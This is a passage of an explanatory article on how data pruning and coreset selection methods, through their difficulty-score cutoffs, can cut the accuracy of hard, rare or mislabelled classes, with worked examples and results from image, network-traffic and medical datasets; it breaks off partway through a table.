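# How data pruning can lower accuracy on hard or rare classes

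## Data pruning, difficulty scores and per-class accuracy

Data pruning removes examples from a labelled training set before the final training run of a machine-learning model. When the remaining set is small, researchers often call this coreset selection. The usual method gives every example a difficulty score, which estimates how hard the example is for a model to learn, and then drops examples from one end of the ranking. Researchers have mostly judged the result by average accuracy on a test set. But a classifier's average accuracy can stay respectable while its per-class accuracy, the share of a class's test examples that it labels correctly, drops steeply for one or two classes.

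In *RCAP*, Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026) trained a classifier to sort photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of more than 600,000 images of living things, into 13 broad classes. With all the data, the classifier averaged 83.6% accuracy over the 13 classes and reached 69.7% on the worst one. They then removed half of the photographs with TDDS, a 2024 method that scores examples by how much their gradients vary during training. The average fell only to 80.3%, but accuracy on the worst class fell to 49.3%. Losing half of the data doesn't by itself explain this drop, because another method, Coverage-centric Coreset Selection, removed just as many photographs and left the worst class at 65.6%, with an average slightly above that of training on all the data. When TDDS removed nine tenths of the photographs, the classifier got every test image of its worst class wrong but still averaged 63.2%.

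*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several pruning methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 classes and 500 training images in each. The method called dynamic uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy. But when it cut the training set to a tenth of its original size, it removed every image from some classes, so a network trained on the remaining data could not learn those classes. The paper uses the term classification bias for large differences in accuracy between the classes of one classifier.

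### The pruning procedure and its cost

People prune mostly for practical reasons. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) lists computing time, memory, energy, carbon emissions and the storage limits of small devices. Training the same kind of model repeatedly, as engineers do when they try out different settings, also takes less computation with a smaller set. Sorscher and colleagues offered a theoretical reason in 2022. Test error normally falls slowly as a dataset grows, following a power law, but they argued that pruning with a good enough ranking of the examples could make it fall faster.

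A practitioner first trains a preliminary model on the full dataset, called the query model, which is used only for scoring. They score every training example with it, rank the examples by score, and cut the ranked list to the desired size. They then train a new model from scratch on the remaining examples. Class-agnostic selection ranks all examples together and cuts the list without regard to class.

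The fraction of the whole set that survives is the density, so a set of 50,000 images at 30% density holds 15,000. Class density is the same fraction computed inside one class. If class k starts with N_k examples and keeps a fraction d_k of them, the overall density d of a set of N examples satisfies

d · N = Σ d_k · N_k.

The average of the class densities, weighted by class size, is therefore d, but the equation still allows a class to have a density of zero. Applying a single cutoff to the whole set generally leaves classes with different densities.

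Whether pruning saves computation depends on how much computation the scores require. Cho, Shin and colleagues, in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, point out that many methods first train a model fully on the whole dataset, so pruning takes more computation than simply training. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, timed the whole pipeline. On ImageNet (1.28 million images), choosing a 5% subset took between 62% and 77% of the total time for the non-trivial methods they timed. They also set sixteen time budgets across two smaller datasets and let each method use its best combination of subset size and training length. No elaborate method won at any budget; the winners were class-balanced random subsets, fresh random draws in every epoch (one pass through the training data), and shorter training on the full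 set.

The compute used to select a subset by score can be spread over many training runs if the subset is reused. But a random subset of the same size shortens training just as much and takes almost no compute to select. A scored subset is therefore worth using only if it gives better accuracy, so it matters a good deal which classes that accuracy is measured on.

### What the scores measure

Most of the standard scores date from 2019 to 2023, and newer methods still build on them.

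EL2N, which Paul and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures the error in the query model's predicted probabilities early in training. Let p be the vector of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes, and let y be the one-hot label, a vector with 1 in the position of the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. The score is the length of the difference between them:

EL2N = ‖p − y‖₂.

The EL2N score equals 0 when the model puts all its probability on the labelled class, and √2, about 1.41, when it puts all of it on one wrong class. Suppose a model gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for ship. If the label is "cat", subtracting the one-hot label from these probabilities gives (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02), and the score is √0.0168, or about 0.13. If the label is "dog", the difference is (0.90, −0.92, 0.02) and the score is √1.6568, or about 1.29. A high score therefore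 means that the model is confidently wrong about the label. A middling score can mean that it is undecided, since a model that gives each of the three classes a probability of one third scores about 0.82 whatever the label.

GraNd, from the same paper, is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, computed at a single example. Training on an example with a high GraNd score would change the parameters a lot. EL2N approximates GraNd with less computation. Both scores need only about ten epochs of training, and researchers usually average them over several runs. Vysogorets and colleagues, for example, used five random seeds.

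The forgetting count is older and was introduced by Toneva and colleagues in 2019. It is the number of times during training that the query model misclassifies an example it had earlier classified correctly. An example that the model never classifies correctly therefore has a count of zero, and must be assigned a high count by convention if it is to be ranked as hard.

Dynamic uncertainty, which He and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much the query model's probability for the labelled class varies during training. The score is the variance of that probability within a sliding window of epochs, averaged over the run. Cho and colleagues write it with the standard deviation instead. A high score means that the prediction kept changing, which is not quite the same as difficulty. When Cho and colleagues plotted the mean of this probability against its spread, examples started with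 a low mean and a low spread, moved to a high spread, and ended with a high mean and a low spread as the model learned them. An example that the model never learns stays near the starting point, so it gets a low score, as does one that the model learns at once. Selecting the highest scores discards both, which may be why dynamic uncertainty was so severe on the low-accuracy classes of CIFAR-100. Cho and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying the spread by one minus the mean, which raises the relative score of examples that the model still gets wrong.

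Some scores use the geometry of embeddings, the vectors that a trained network produces from images. Images that the network treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. Sorscher and colleagues grouped the embeddings into clusters without using labels, and scored each image by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. If labels are available, the score can instead be the distance from the mean embedding of the image's class. In both cases, a high score means the image is atypical.

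k-center selection covers the data instead of ranking it. It seeks a subset for which the largest distance from any discarded example to its nearest kept neighbour is as small as possible. An exact solution is out of reach for large sets, so programs build the subset greedily and add, at each step, the example farthest from everything already in it. Under this rule no example has a fixed value, because its usefulness depends on what the subset already contains. Maharana, Yadav and Bansal (2023), in *D2 Pruning*, found that a k-center subset of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, held a disproportionate number of easy examples. Liu and Han ran the rule separately inside each ImageNet class and saw the selection shift away from the class centres, so the tilt towards easy examples is not a fixed property of the method.

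### Which part of the ranking to keep

Keep-hardest, the standard policy for the early scores, retains the highest-scoring examples, on the reasoning that they carry the most information and that the easy ones are redundant. Keep-easiest retains the lowest-scoring examples. The Moderate method avoids both extremes by keeping the examples whose distance from their class centre is closest to the median.

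*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a more elaborate method, CCS. CCS first drops a chosen share of the hardest examples, then divides the remaining range of scores into intervals of equal width, called strata, and samples at random from each. The strata share the budget equally, but if one has fewer examples than its share, CCS keeps them all and divides the unused budget among the others. Suppose the budget is 1,000 examples and three strata hold 100, 600 and 5,000. CCS keeps all 100 from the smallest and 450 from each of the other two, which is 100%, 75% and 9% of the strata. Difficulty scores cluster at the easy end, so the strata with few examples tend to be the hard ones. CCS therefore tends to keep a larger share of the remaining hard examples than of the easy ones, but it always keeps some easy ones.

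How well each policy works depends on density. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *UNSEEN*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2026, trained the same network on subsets of CIFAR-100 and obtained these average accuracies, in per cent (training on the full set gave 79.24):

| Selection | 70% density | 50% density | 30% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.00 | 72.37 | 66.26 |
| Keep-hardest by EL2N | 77.44 | 66.75 | 35.03 |
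| Keep-hardest by forgetting count | 78.16 | 71.74 | 48.48 |
| Nearest the median (Moderate) | 76.06 | 72.84 | 66.38 |
| CCS | 75.66 | 70.49 | 60.81 |

Keeping the hardest examples beats random selection when most of the data remains, but does far worse when only 30% remains. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same reversal on CIFAR-10. When they kept the examples with the highest forgetting counts, accuracy was 95.36% with 70% of the data and 34.03% with 10%, while a random 10% gave 79.04%.

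Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor results of keep-hardest pruning at low density, when little of the data is kept, to poor coverage. Easy examples tend to be in crowded regions of the data, where one example can represent many others, while hard ones tend to be in sparse regions. When most of the data is kept, plenty of easy examples remain under any pruning policy. When little is kept, keep-hardest can empty the crowded regions, where most test examples fall. To check this, Zheng and colleagues measured the average distance from a test image to the nearest kept training image, using the network's internal features. With 70% of the data kept, the distance was 0.492 for keep-hardest by forgetting count and 0.496 for random selection. With 10% kept, it was 0.631 for keep-hardest and 0.589 for random selection. They also proved that a model's loss on the full training set stays below a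 bound that grows with the radius needed to cover the data. The proof assumes that the model fits the kept examples perfectly and that the loss changes smoothly from one input to the next, so it supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for real networks.

At low density, keep-hardest pruning lowers accuracy by removing easy examples, even when it preserves the balance between classes. Liu and Han tested a version of EL2N that kept the hardest examples within each class. On CIFAR-10 at 5% density, it reached 14.98% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, while the worst of 30 random subsets reached 55.52%. Computing the scores after a single epoch lowered EL2N's accuracy further, but even with scores from epoch 20 it was at least 26 points below random selection.

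The evidence for CCS is less settled. Zheng and colleagues reported 85.7% accuracy with CCS at 10% density on CIFAR-10, well above random selection, and Cho and colleagues also found that it beat random selection on ImageNet at 30% and 10% density. But Xu and colleagues found that it did worse than random selection at 30% density on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CCS users must choose an underlying score and how many of the hardest examples to drop, and differences in these choices may explain some of the disagreement. Coding errors can also affect results. Liu and Han found nine errors in DeepCore, a widely used library of selection methods, including a wrong sign that had lowered a standard baseline's accuracy by 5.9 points.

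The experiments consistently show that the fewer examples one keeps, the more of them should be easy. Cho and colleagues build this into their method, which samples from easier parts of the ranking as more data is pruned.

### Hard, rare and mislabelled classes

A high score shows that the query model had trouble with an example, but not why. When many high scores fall in one class, there are at least three different explanations.

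A class may score high because it is hard, meaning difficult to tell from other classes however many examples of it there are. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of every class, yet Hassan and colleagues note that cats and dogs accumulate more loss than the others. A class may also score high because it is rare. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses ShapeNet55, a collection of 3D object models in which the largest class has 6,747 training examples and the smallest has 44. Members of a rare class may look like nothing else in the dataset and still score high because the query model trained on so few of them. A third possible cause is that many of the labels are wrong, which can happen even when the images are common and easy. In the EL2N calculation above, changing only the cat's label raised its score from 0.13 to 1.29.

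Of the three, rarity is the least reliable source of high scores. Zhao and colleagues found that on 3D data with very unequal class sizes, selection by loss or by EL2N favoured the common classes. Keep-hardest pruning can therefore also remove a disproportionate share of a rare class.

Hard classes, rare classes and wrong labels need conflicting remedies. A hard class usually needs more of its examples in the pruned set. A rare class has too few examples to lose any, and may need new data more than it needs any selection rule. Examples with wrong labels should be removed or, better, corrected, but keep-hardest tends to keep them as they are. Suppose 2% of 50,000 labels are wrong and all 1,000 of those examples are among the 5,000 with the highest difficulty scores. If keep-hardest retains 10% of the data, 20% of the labels in the pruned set are wrong.

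Researchers have tried several ways to filter out examples that may be mislabelled or corrupted. Area under the margin, a measure that Pleiss and colleagues designed in 2020 to find mislabelled data, compares the model's output for the labelled class with its highest output for any other class. A low value suggests that the label is wrong. CCS discards the hardest examples before sampling from the rest. Hassan and colleagues use a method that picks new examples in every epoch, favouring those with high loss. They cap the loss at the highest value seen before training began, on the assumption that a higher loss may reflect a wrong label or a corrupted image. A correctly labelled but unusual photograph of a cat can fail all three of these rules of thumb, so they may throw out good examples in a hard class.

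Counting the labels is enough to identify a rare class, but someone has to look at the images to distinguish a hard class from a mislabelled one. The categories also overlap, since a rare class can be hard, and annotators presumably make more mistakes on classes that are difficult to tell apart.

### Differences between training runs

Difficulty scores also depend on the random seed. Xu and colleagues scored CIFAR-100 twice, using the same procedure with different seeds. The correlation between the two image rankings was 0.43, so one ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Many images would therefore move across the pruning cutoff from one run to the next.

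They trace the problem to scoring examples with a model trained on those same examples. Such a model fits nearly all of them. Under the usual procedure, more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images and 78% of CIFAR-100 images had entropy scores close to zero, and a small random disturbance can reorder scores that are nearly equal. They instead split the dataset into four parts, train one model on each, and score every image only with the three models that did not train on it. With this method, the correlation between two runs rose to 0.92.

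Some of that gain probably comes from averaging three models rather than from using held-out ones. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result about averages of noisy measurements, averaging three rankings that correlate at 0.43 would raise the correlation to about 0.69, which is roughly half of the improvement. The 0.43 correlation also does not apply to every score. Xu and colleagues use entropy by default, defined as the model's loss on the labelled example, whereas researchers compute EL2N early in training, before the model has fitted most of the data, and average it over several runs.

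Besides steadying the ranking, the change of procedure affected classes differently. When Xu and colleagues compared the held-out scores with the usual ones, most images of the hardest class moved up in priority and most images of the easiest class moved down. The way a score is computed can therefore alter how many examples each class loses, even with the same dataset and cutoff.

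## Why a single score cutoff keeps different shares of different classes

Class-agnostic selection takes no account of class, but it still changes the mix of classes. The argument is short:

1. Difficulty scores have different distributions in different classes.
2. Class-agnostic selection applies the same cutoff to every class.
3. Classes therefore keep different shares of their examples, even if they all started with the same number.

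The statement about the cutoff is true by definition, so everything depends on how far the score distributions differ and on where the cutoff falls. Let F_k(t) be the share of class k's examples that score below a cutoff t. Under keep-hardest, the density of class k is

d_k = 1 − F_k(t),

and under keep-easiest it is F_k(t). Two classes keep equal shares only if the same fraction of each lies below t.

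### A worked example with two classes

Suppose that classes A and B have 1,000 examples each and that the scores within each class follow a normal distribution. A is the easier class, with a mean score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. An engineer wants to keep the hardest 1,000 of the 2,000 examples. The number of A examples above the cutoff must then equal the number of B examples below it, which happens when the cutoff lies as many standard deviations above A's mean as below B's:

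(t − 0.2) / 0.1 = (0.5 − t) / 0.15.

The solution is t = 0.32, which is 1.2 standard deviations from each mean. About 11.5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.2 standard deviations above its mean, so the pruned set contains about 115 examples of A and 885 of B. If the engineer keeps the easiest half instead, the cutoff stays at 0.32 and the shares swap. Other policies give other splits:

| Policy | Cutoff | Share of A kept | Share of B kept |
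|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hardest 50% | 0.32 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| Keep the easiest 50% | 0.32 | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| Drop the hardest 20% | 0.54 | almost 100% | 60% |
| Drop the easiest 20% | 0.17 | 61% | 99% |
| Keep the hardest 10% | 0.63 | 0% | 20% |
| Keep the easiest 10% | 0.11 | 19.5% | 0.5% |

People drop the hardest 20% of examples to get rid of wrong labels. Here, that removes 400 examples, practically all of them from B, which loses 40% of its examples. The expected loss from A is less than one example.

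The direction of the policy therefore determines which class loses more examples. Keep-hardest removes more of the easy class, while keep-easiest, or any other rule that discards the hardest examples first, removes more of the hard class. Saying that data pruning removes hard classes is incomplete without saying which end of the ranking is discarded. The loss grows as density falls, and at 10% density either policy removes nearly all of the class it disfavors.

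Cutting both ends of the ranking reduces the difference between the classes. If the engineer drops the hardest quarter and the easiest quarter, the pruned set keeps 52% of A and 48% of B. But this near-balance depends partly on the numbers in this example. A narrower slice from the middle of the ranking, 10% of the data, would hold about 12% of A and 8% of B.

A single cutoff can keep different shares of two classes even when their average scores are the same, so comparing averages can miss the difference. Suppose classes A and B have the same mean score, but B's standard deviation is twice A's. A cutoff at that mean splits both classes in half. But if the engineer keeps only the hardest 10% of the data, about 3% of A and 17% of B remain, because B's scores are more spread out and more of them are above the cutoff.

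Vysogorets and colleagues describe a related case, in which the score is an example's distance from the mean of its own class. They place two equally large classes on a line, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with 1, and remove every point within a fixed margin of its class mean. Removing half of all the points requires a margin of about 0.46, which removes 64% of the compact class but only 36% of the spread-out one. The shares differ because measuring from each class's own mean corrects for where the class lies but not for how widely its examples scatter.

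### Evidence from classes of equal or similar size

In Appendix H of their 2022 paper, Sorscher and colleagues documented the imbalance with a class balance score, which measures how evenly a pruned version of ImageNet covers its 1,000 classes. The score uses every pair of classes, whereas the standard measure compares only the largest class with the smallest. For each pair, it divides the number of images in the smaller class by the number in the larger one, then averages these ratios over all pairs. A dataset with classes of equal size scores 100%.

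The worked example has only one pair of classes, so its class balance score is a single ratio. Keeping the hardest half leaves 115 examples of A and 885 of B, for a score of 115/885, or 13%. Dropping the hardest 20% gives a score of 600/1,000, or 60%.

Sorscher and colleagues calculated the class balance score for ImageNet after pruning with ten different metrics, including forgetting counts, two versions of EL2N and the distance from a cluster centre. For every metric, the score fell as they pruned more, whether they removed the easy images or the hard ones. The exception was random pruning, which keeps the same expected share of every class.

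When they plotted the scores class by class, they found that in many classes most or even all of the images had very low scores, and in others most or all had very high ones. Cutting from either end of the ranking therefore removes images from particular classes first. The more extreme ImageNet classes were similar to the worked example, in which the two distributions barely overlap. In their main ImageNet experiments, they guaranteed every class a minimum number of images.

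The class balance score doesn't show which class was pruned more heavily. In the worked example, it is 13% whether the engineer keeps the hardest half or the easiest half. It also barely changes when one class among many is lost. If a pruning rule deleted one of 1,000 equal classes and left the rest untouched, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs would change, and the score would still be 99.8%. Checking the worst class requires looking at the individual class densities.

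CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 give a cleaner test than ImageNet because all classes within each dataset have the same number of training images, so class size can't explain gaps in per-class accuracy. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Identifying Key Challenges of Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained ten networks on each dataset and found large gaps, which were wider on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 and three simpler image datasets, class averages of the difficulty scores EL2N, forgetting counts and area under the margin tracked per-class accuracy much better than measures computed from the images without a trained model. One reason, according to Xu and colleagues, is that models tend to learn the simpler classes first.

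Pukowski and Osmani also used average difficulty to divide each dataset into easy and hard classes. They found that the easy classes outnumbered the hard ones, and that the hard ones were further from the average. This suggests that keep-hardest pruning would remove a moderate amount from many easy classes, while keep-easiest pruning would remove a large amount from a few hard ones.

Actual selections show the same imbalance. In *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied keep-hardest by EL2N to CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size, and obtained very unequal numbers of images per class. Vysogorets and colleagues measured class densities on CIFAR-100 and other balanced sets. Most of the methods they tried removed more from the classes that were easy for a model trained on all the data, as expected from keep-hardest. The forgetting count showed this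 tendency most strongly, yet at low density it left more balanced sets than EL2N or GraNd did. Dynamic uncertainty removed more from the hard classes and deleted some classes of CIFAR-100 entirely.

The choice of score can therefore reverse which classes lose more examples, even under nominally the same policy. In a less drastic change of score, Pukowski and Osmani replaced area under the margin with EL2N or the forgetting count, and 10% to 60% of the removed examples changed, depending on how much they pruned.

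By 2025, some researchers routinely corrected for this imbalance. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) equalises the classes as far as possible before comparing selection methods, because raw scores can cause unintended class imbalance in the subset.

### Why rare classes tend to score high

Many real datasets have classes of unequal size, and the scores partly reflect those sizes. Google's *Datasets*, a tutorial for developers, gives the example of a dataset with 200 sunflowers and 2 roses. A neural network learns from small batches of examples and adjusts its parameters after each batch. With 20 flowers per batch, about four in five randomly drawn batches contain no rose, so nearly every adjustment improves the network's handling of sunflowers.

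According to the tutorial, standard training also mixes up two things a model should learn: what each class looks like and how common it is. This can raise the difficulty scores of a rare class. Suppose a network has so far learned only how common the two flowers are, so it gives every image a probability of 0.99 for sunflower and 0.01 for rose. With two classes, the EL2N score is √2 times the probability given to the wrong class, so every sunflower scores about 0.014 and every rose about 1.40. The roses score about a hundred times higher, although the network has learned nothing yet about what either flower looks like.

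The gap should shrink as the network learns to recognise roses. But people compute EL2N early in training, when much of the gap may remain, and scores that add up a model's behaviour over many epochs include those early epochs. The network also has fewer examples of a rare class to generalise from, so images in that class may stay difficult for longer.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which class sizes shrink steadily from the most common class to the rarest. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, trained it on this data for a few epochs, and computed EL2N for each image. Then they dropped the 20% of images with the highest scores. The rarest class kept 58% of its images, while the most common class kept 91%. Random pruning would have kept about 80% of each.

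The rarest class lost 42% of its images, while the most common class lost 9%. In the long-tailed sets that Zhang and colleagues use for their main comparisons, the largest class is ten times the size of the smallest. Removing the same percentages from those two classes would leave the largest almost sixteen times the size of the smallest. Pruning meant to remove bad examples can therefore make an existing imbalance worse, even when it keeps four fifths of the data.

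Many of the newer selection methods discard the hardest examples when they prune heavily. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that these methods therefore systematically under-select rare classes is too broad. CCS, for instance, partly offsets that first cut by favouring the hard examples that remain. Hassan and colleagues report that on imbalanced data their own method keeps most or all of the examples in the small classes and cuts from the large ones, and they believe that CCS benefits from the same effect. Their method's preference for high loss fits the pattern in the worked example, but the method also takes class into account, so its results don't isolate the effect of a single cutoff.

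Rare classes do not always score high, as the 3D data of Zhao and colleagues showed. Pukowski and Osmani also cite earlier work on long-tailed data in which rare classes were not always harder. A rare class that looks like nothing else in the dataset may be easy to learn from a few examples. Rarity makes a high score more likely, but it is not enough to predict how a particular class will score.

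### Network traffic and medical images

Tsai, Zheng and Prakash (2025), in *Class-Proportional Coreset Selection for Difficulty-Separable Data*, argue that the problem is hard to see on standard image benchmarks because their classes are unusually similar in difficulty. They studied two fields where they expected much larger differences between classes. In network intrusion detection, a model has to pick out attacks from ordinary traffic, which is abundant, repetitive and easy to classify. In medical imaging, common conditions are easy to learn, while rare or ambiguous ones stay hard.

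Tsai and colleagues lost an entire class from their largest dataset, CICIDS2017, when they dropped only the hardest 1% of its records. The dataset has about 2.83 million records of network traffic in 15 classes. More than 80% of the records are harmless, and the attack classes range from 231,073 records down to 11 for Heartbleed, an attack on encryption software. The lost class was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page. It has 652 records, while 1% of the dataset is more than 28,000. The eleven smallest attack classes together make up only 1.4% of the dataset, so a model could misclassify every record in them and still be almost 99% accurate on test data with the same mix of classes.

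To measure how far the classes of a dataset differ, Tsai and colleagues define a Class Difficulty Separability Coefficient. For each of the C classes, they estimate the distribution P_c of its difficulty scores by smoothing the scores into a curve. They average these curves, with equal weight for each class whatever its size, to get a mixture M. The coefficient is

δ = [H(M) − (1/C) Σ H(P_c)] / log₂ C,

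where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the classes have the same score distribution, the mixture is no more spread out than its parts and δ is 0. If the distributions do not overlap at all, δ is 1. The part in square brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is also the average amount of information, in bits, that an example's score gives about its class when all classes are equally common. Dividing by log₂ C, the most that a score could give, puts datasets with different numbers of classes on the same scale.

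For classes A and B in the worked example, δ is about 0.61, which is higher than in any dataset that Tsai and colleagues measured. Their highest value was 0.489, for CTU-13, a collection of traffic from computers infected with botnet software. The value for CIFAR-10 was 0.043.

They then compared class-agnostic selection with what they call class-proportional selection, which gives each class a budget in proportion to its size and applies the selection rule within each class. If a dataset is pruned to 10% of its original size, a class of 5,000 examples gets a budget of 500, however hard the class is. Each class also has a minimum budget, and if the minimums push the total over the limit, the program takes the excess from the largest classes.

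Tsai and colleagues made class-proportional versions of three methods: keep-hardest, a sliding window that keeps a continuous stretch of the difficulty ranking, and CCS. They scored difficulty by area under the margin, summed over training, so a low value means a hard example. Besides CICIDS2017 and CTU-13, they used UNSW-NB15, another network traffic dataset, and two medical image datasets, BloodMNIST (eight types of blood cell) and DermaMNIST (seven types of skin lesion). They chose small networks for most of the datasets because larger ones learned the data so quickly that the training history gave little information about difficulty.

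The class-proportional versions did better than the originals, particularly after heavy pruning. On CTU-13 with 90% of the data removed, class-proportional CCS matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset. With 99% removed, accuracy fell by 2.58 points with class-proportional CCS and by 7.59 points with ordinary CCS. Recall on the attack traffic, the share of attacks the model detected, fell by 0.19 and 4.11 points respectively. Precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks, fell by 0.49 and 4.57 points.

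The next table gives the advantage of class-proportional CCS over ordinary CCS, in percentage points, at the highest pruning rate tried on each dataset. That rate was 99.9% for CICIDS2017 and 99% for the other two network traffic datasets. For the medical images, Tsai and colleagues reported only accuracy.

| Dataset | δ | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.067 | +1.06 | +4.87 | +1.98 |
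| DermaMNIST | 0.082 | +1.21 | – | – |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.114 | +3.51 | +5.37 | +14.32 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.280 | +7.57 | – | – |
| CTU-13 | 0.489 | +5.01 | +4.08 | +3.91 |

The gain in accuracy mostly rises with the coefficient, as Tsai and colleagues predicted, although the top two datasets are in the wrong order. But there are only five datasets, and they also differ in size, in the network used and in how much data the researchers removed. The gains in recall don't follow the prediction. The largest by far is on CICIDS2017, where the coefficient is only 0.114.

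The formula helps explain this because it averages over all classes, so δ can stay low even when one or two classes are at high risk of losing many of their examples. Suppose 14 of a dataset's 15 classes have identical score distributions, and the last doesn't overlap with them at all. A single cutoff could delete that class and leave the others untouched, but δ would be only 0.09. The coefficient is therefore a better guide to overall imbalance than to how much the worst-affected class could lose.

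The gain of 14.32 points on CICIDS2017 reflects a combination of proportional shares, a minimum budget for the rarest classes and selection within each class. At 99.9% pruning, a proportional budget keeps one record in a thousand, so it rounds down to zero for a class with 652 records and for the three smaller classes. These four classes keep any records only because of the minimum budget. Since the recall figure covers the attack classes together, it doesn't show which attacks the model became better at detecting.

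Tsai and colleagues also tried different difficulty scores. With class-proportional CCS on UNSW-NB15 at 90% pruning, accuracy was 96.73% with area under the margin, 95.93% with the forgetting count and 95.66% with EL2N. Once the class budgets were fixed, the choice of score changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. However, UNSW-NB15 has the lowest coefficient of the five datasets, so it is not the hardest test of that claim.

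### When a single cutoff does little harm

If all classes have the same score distribution, one cutoff keeps the same share of each, apart from chance variation, so class-agnostic selection is harmless in this respect. Tsai and colleagues give CIFAR-10, whose classes have broadly overlapping scores, as the closest example, and they consider class-agnostic methods well suited to balanced benchmarks like it.

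But even a coefficient of 0.043 allows large differences between classes. Two classes have about that coefficient if their scores are normally distributed with equal spread and their means are half a standard deviation apart. Keeping the hardest half of the data would then keep 60% of the harder class and 40% of the easier one. Keeping the hardest 10% would keep about 14% and 6%, leaving the harder class more than twice as large. With ten classes, the same coefficient allows bigger differences because the formula divides by log₂ 10 instead of 1. This is consistent with the very unequal classes that Zhang and colleagues obtained from CIFAR-10 with EL2N, although Tsai and colleagues used a different score. On CIFAR-10, a single cutoff is therefore fairly safe while most of the data remains, but less safe as more is pruned.

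Class size also limits the share of a class that pruning can remove. If pruning removes a fraction q of the whole dataset, and a class makes up a fraction s of it, the class can lose at most q/s of its examples. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the dataset, so pruning 5% of the dataset can remove at most half of any class. Pruning 1% of CICIDS2017 can remove at most 1.2% of the harmless traffic records, but it could remove every cross-site scripting record, because that class makes up only 0.023% of the data.

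Once the examples have scores, an engineer can count how many from each class fall on either side of a cutoff. This makes it easy to check whether the cutoff is safe before training on the pruned set.

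## How the number and the choice of kept examples affect each class's accuracy

Counting the examples on each side of a pruning cutoff shows how many each class will lose, but not how much its accuracy will fall. Pruning affects per-class accuracy in three ways. It leaves less training data, which raises error even when every class keeps the same share of its examples. It can change the class mix, which shifts the model's predictions towards the classes that kept a larger share. It also determines which examples remain in each class, so two pruned sets with identical class counts can produce different classifiers.

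Zhao and colleagues combine these effects in one bound. Let π_y be the share of class y in the test data, ρ_y its share of the pruned training set, and m_y the number of its examples that remain. A model's average loss on the pruned set then differs from its expected loss on test data by at most about

Σ π_y · (c_y / m_y^γ + b_y) + 2B · TV(π, ρ).

The fraction c_y / m_y^γ accounts for the amount of data. It is larger for more complex classes and shrinks as m_y grows, at a rate set by γ, which is usually 1/2 for random samples. The term b_y is the bias from choosing examples non-randomly. The last term accounts for the class mix. In it, B is the largest possible loss, and TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares in the test data and those in the pruned set. If two classes are equally common in the test data but make up one third and two thirds of the pruned set,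 TV is 1/6. Because the formula is only an upper bound, it can't show which effect matters most in practice.

### Less data, with equal shares

A simple learning curve shows why equal shares don't mean equal losses. Suppose that a class's error falls with the square root of its number of training examples:

error = a / √n.

Keeping a fraction d of a class multiplies its error by 1/√d. If an engineer keeps a random quarter of every class, each error doubles. An easy class's error rises from 5% to 10% and a hard class's from 20% to 40%, so the easy class loses 5 points of accuracy and the hard class loses 20. To limit both losses to 5 points, the engineer would have to keep 25% of the easy class and 64% of the hard one.

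Equal shares aren't even the best choice for average error. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derived the best allocation for curves of this kind, and Zhao and colleagues later reached the same formula. With a square-root curve, each class should get a number of examples proportional to (π·a)^(2/3). Suppose the two classes above are equally common and each start with 1,000 examples, and only 1,000 can be kept in total. Keeping 500 of each gives errors of 7.1% and 28.3%, or 17.7% on average. The formula keeps 284 easy examples and 716 hard ones, which gives 9.4% and 23.6%, or 16.5% on average. It also gives rare classes a larger share of the training set than they have of the test data. If two classes have the same curve and one makes up 10% of the test data, that class should make up about 19% of the training set.

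The square root is a convenient assumption that does not always hold. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), the exponent of 1/2 applies only to the excess error, the part above the lowest error that the chosen kind of model could reach. If 15 of the hard class's 20 points of error are unavoidable, keeping a quarter of the data raises its error to 25% rather than 40%. If zero error is attainable, the exponent doubles to 1, and keeping a quarter of the data multiplies the error by four. The theory behind such curves is also incomplete. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), the usual bounds let the worst-case data distribution change with the sample size, whereas a real learning curve describes a single fixed distribution.

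Rolf and colleagues tested how well such curves fit real data. They varied the number of training examples from two groups in each of five datasets, and fitted each group's loss with one term for the number of examples from that group and another for the total number. On four classes of CIFAR-10, with animals and vehicles as the groups, the exponents for the group's own examples were 0.47 and 0.54, and the total hardly mattered. On the other four datasets (skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes), the exponents for the group's own examples ranged from about 0.02 to 0.21. With an exponent of 0.21, keeping a quarter of a group's examples raises that part of its loss by only a third. The fits are loose, and Rolf and colleagues caution against taking the parameters literally, but the results suggest that the square root exaggerates the effect on many datasets.

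Random pruning gives a more direct check, because it keeps about the same share of every class. Vysogorets and colleagues report these errors before and after random pruning to 30% density (TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes):

| Dataset | Average error, full data | Average error, 30% density | Worst-class error, full data | Worst-class error, 30% density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
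| CIFAR-10 | 7.2% | 13.2% | 15.2% | 24.5% |
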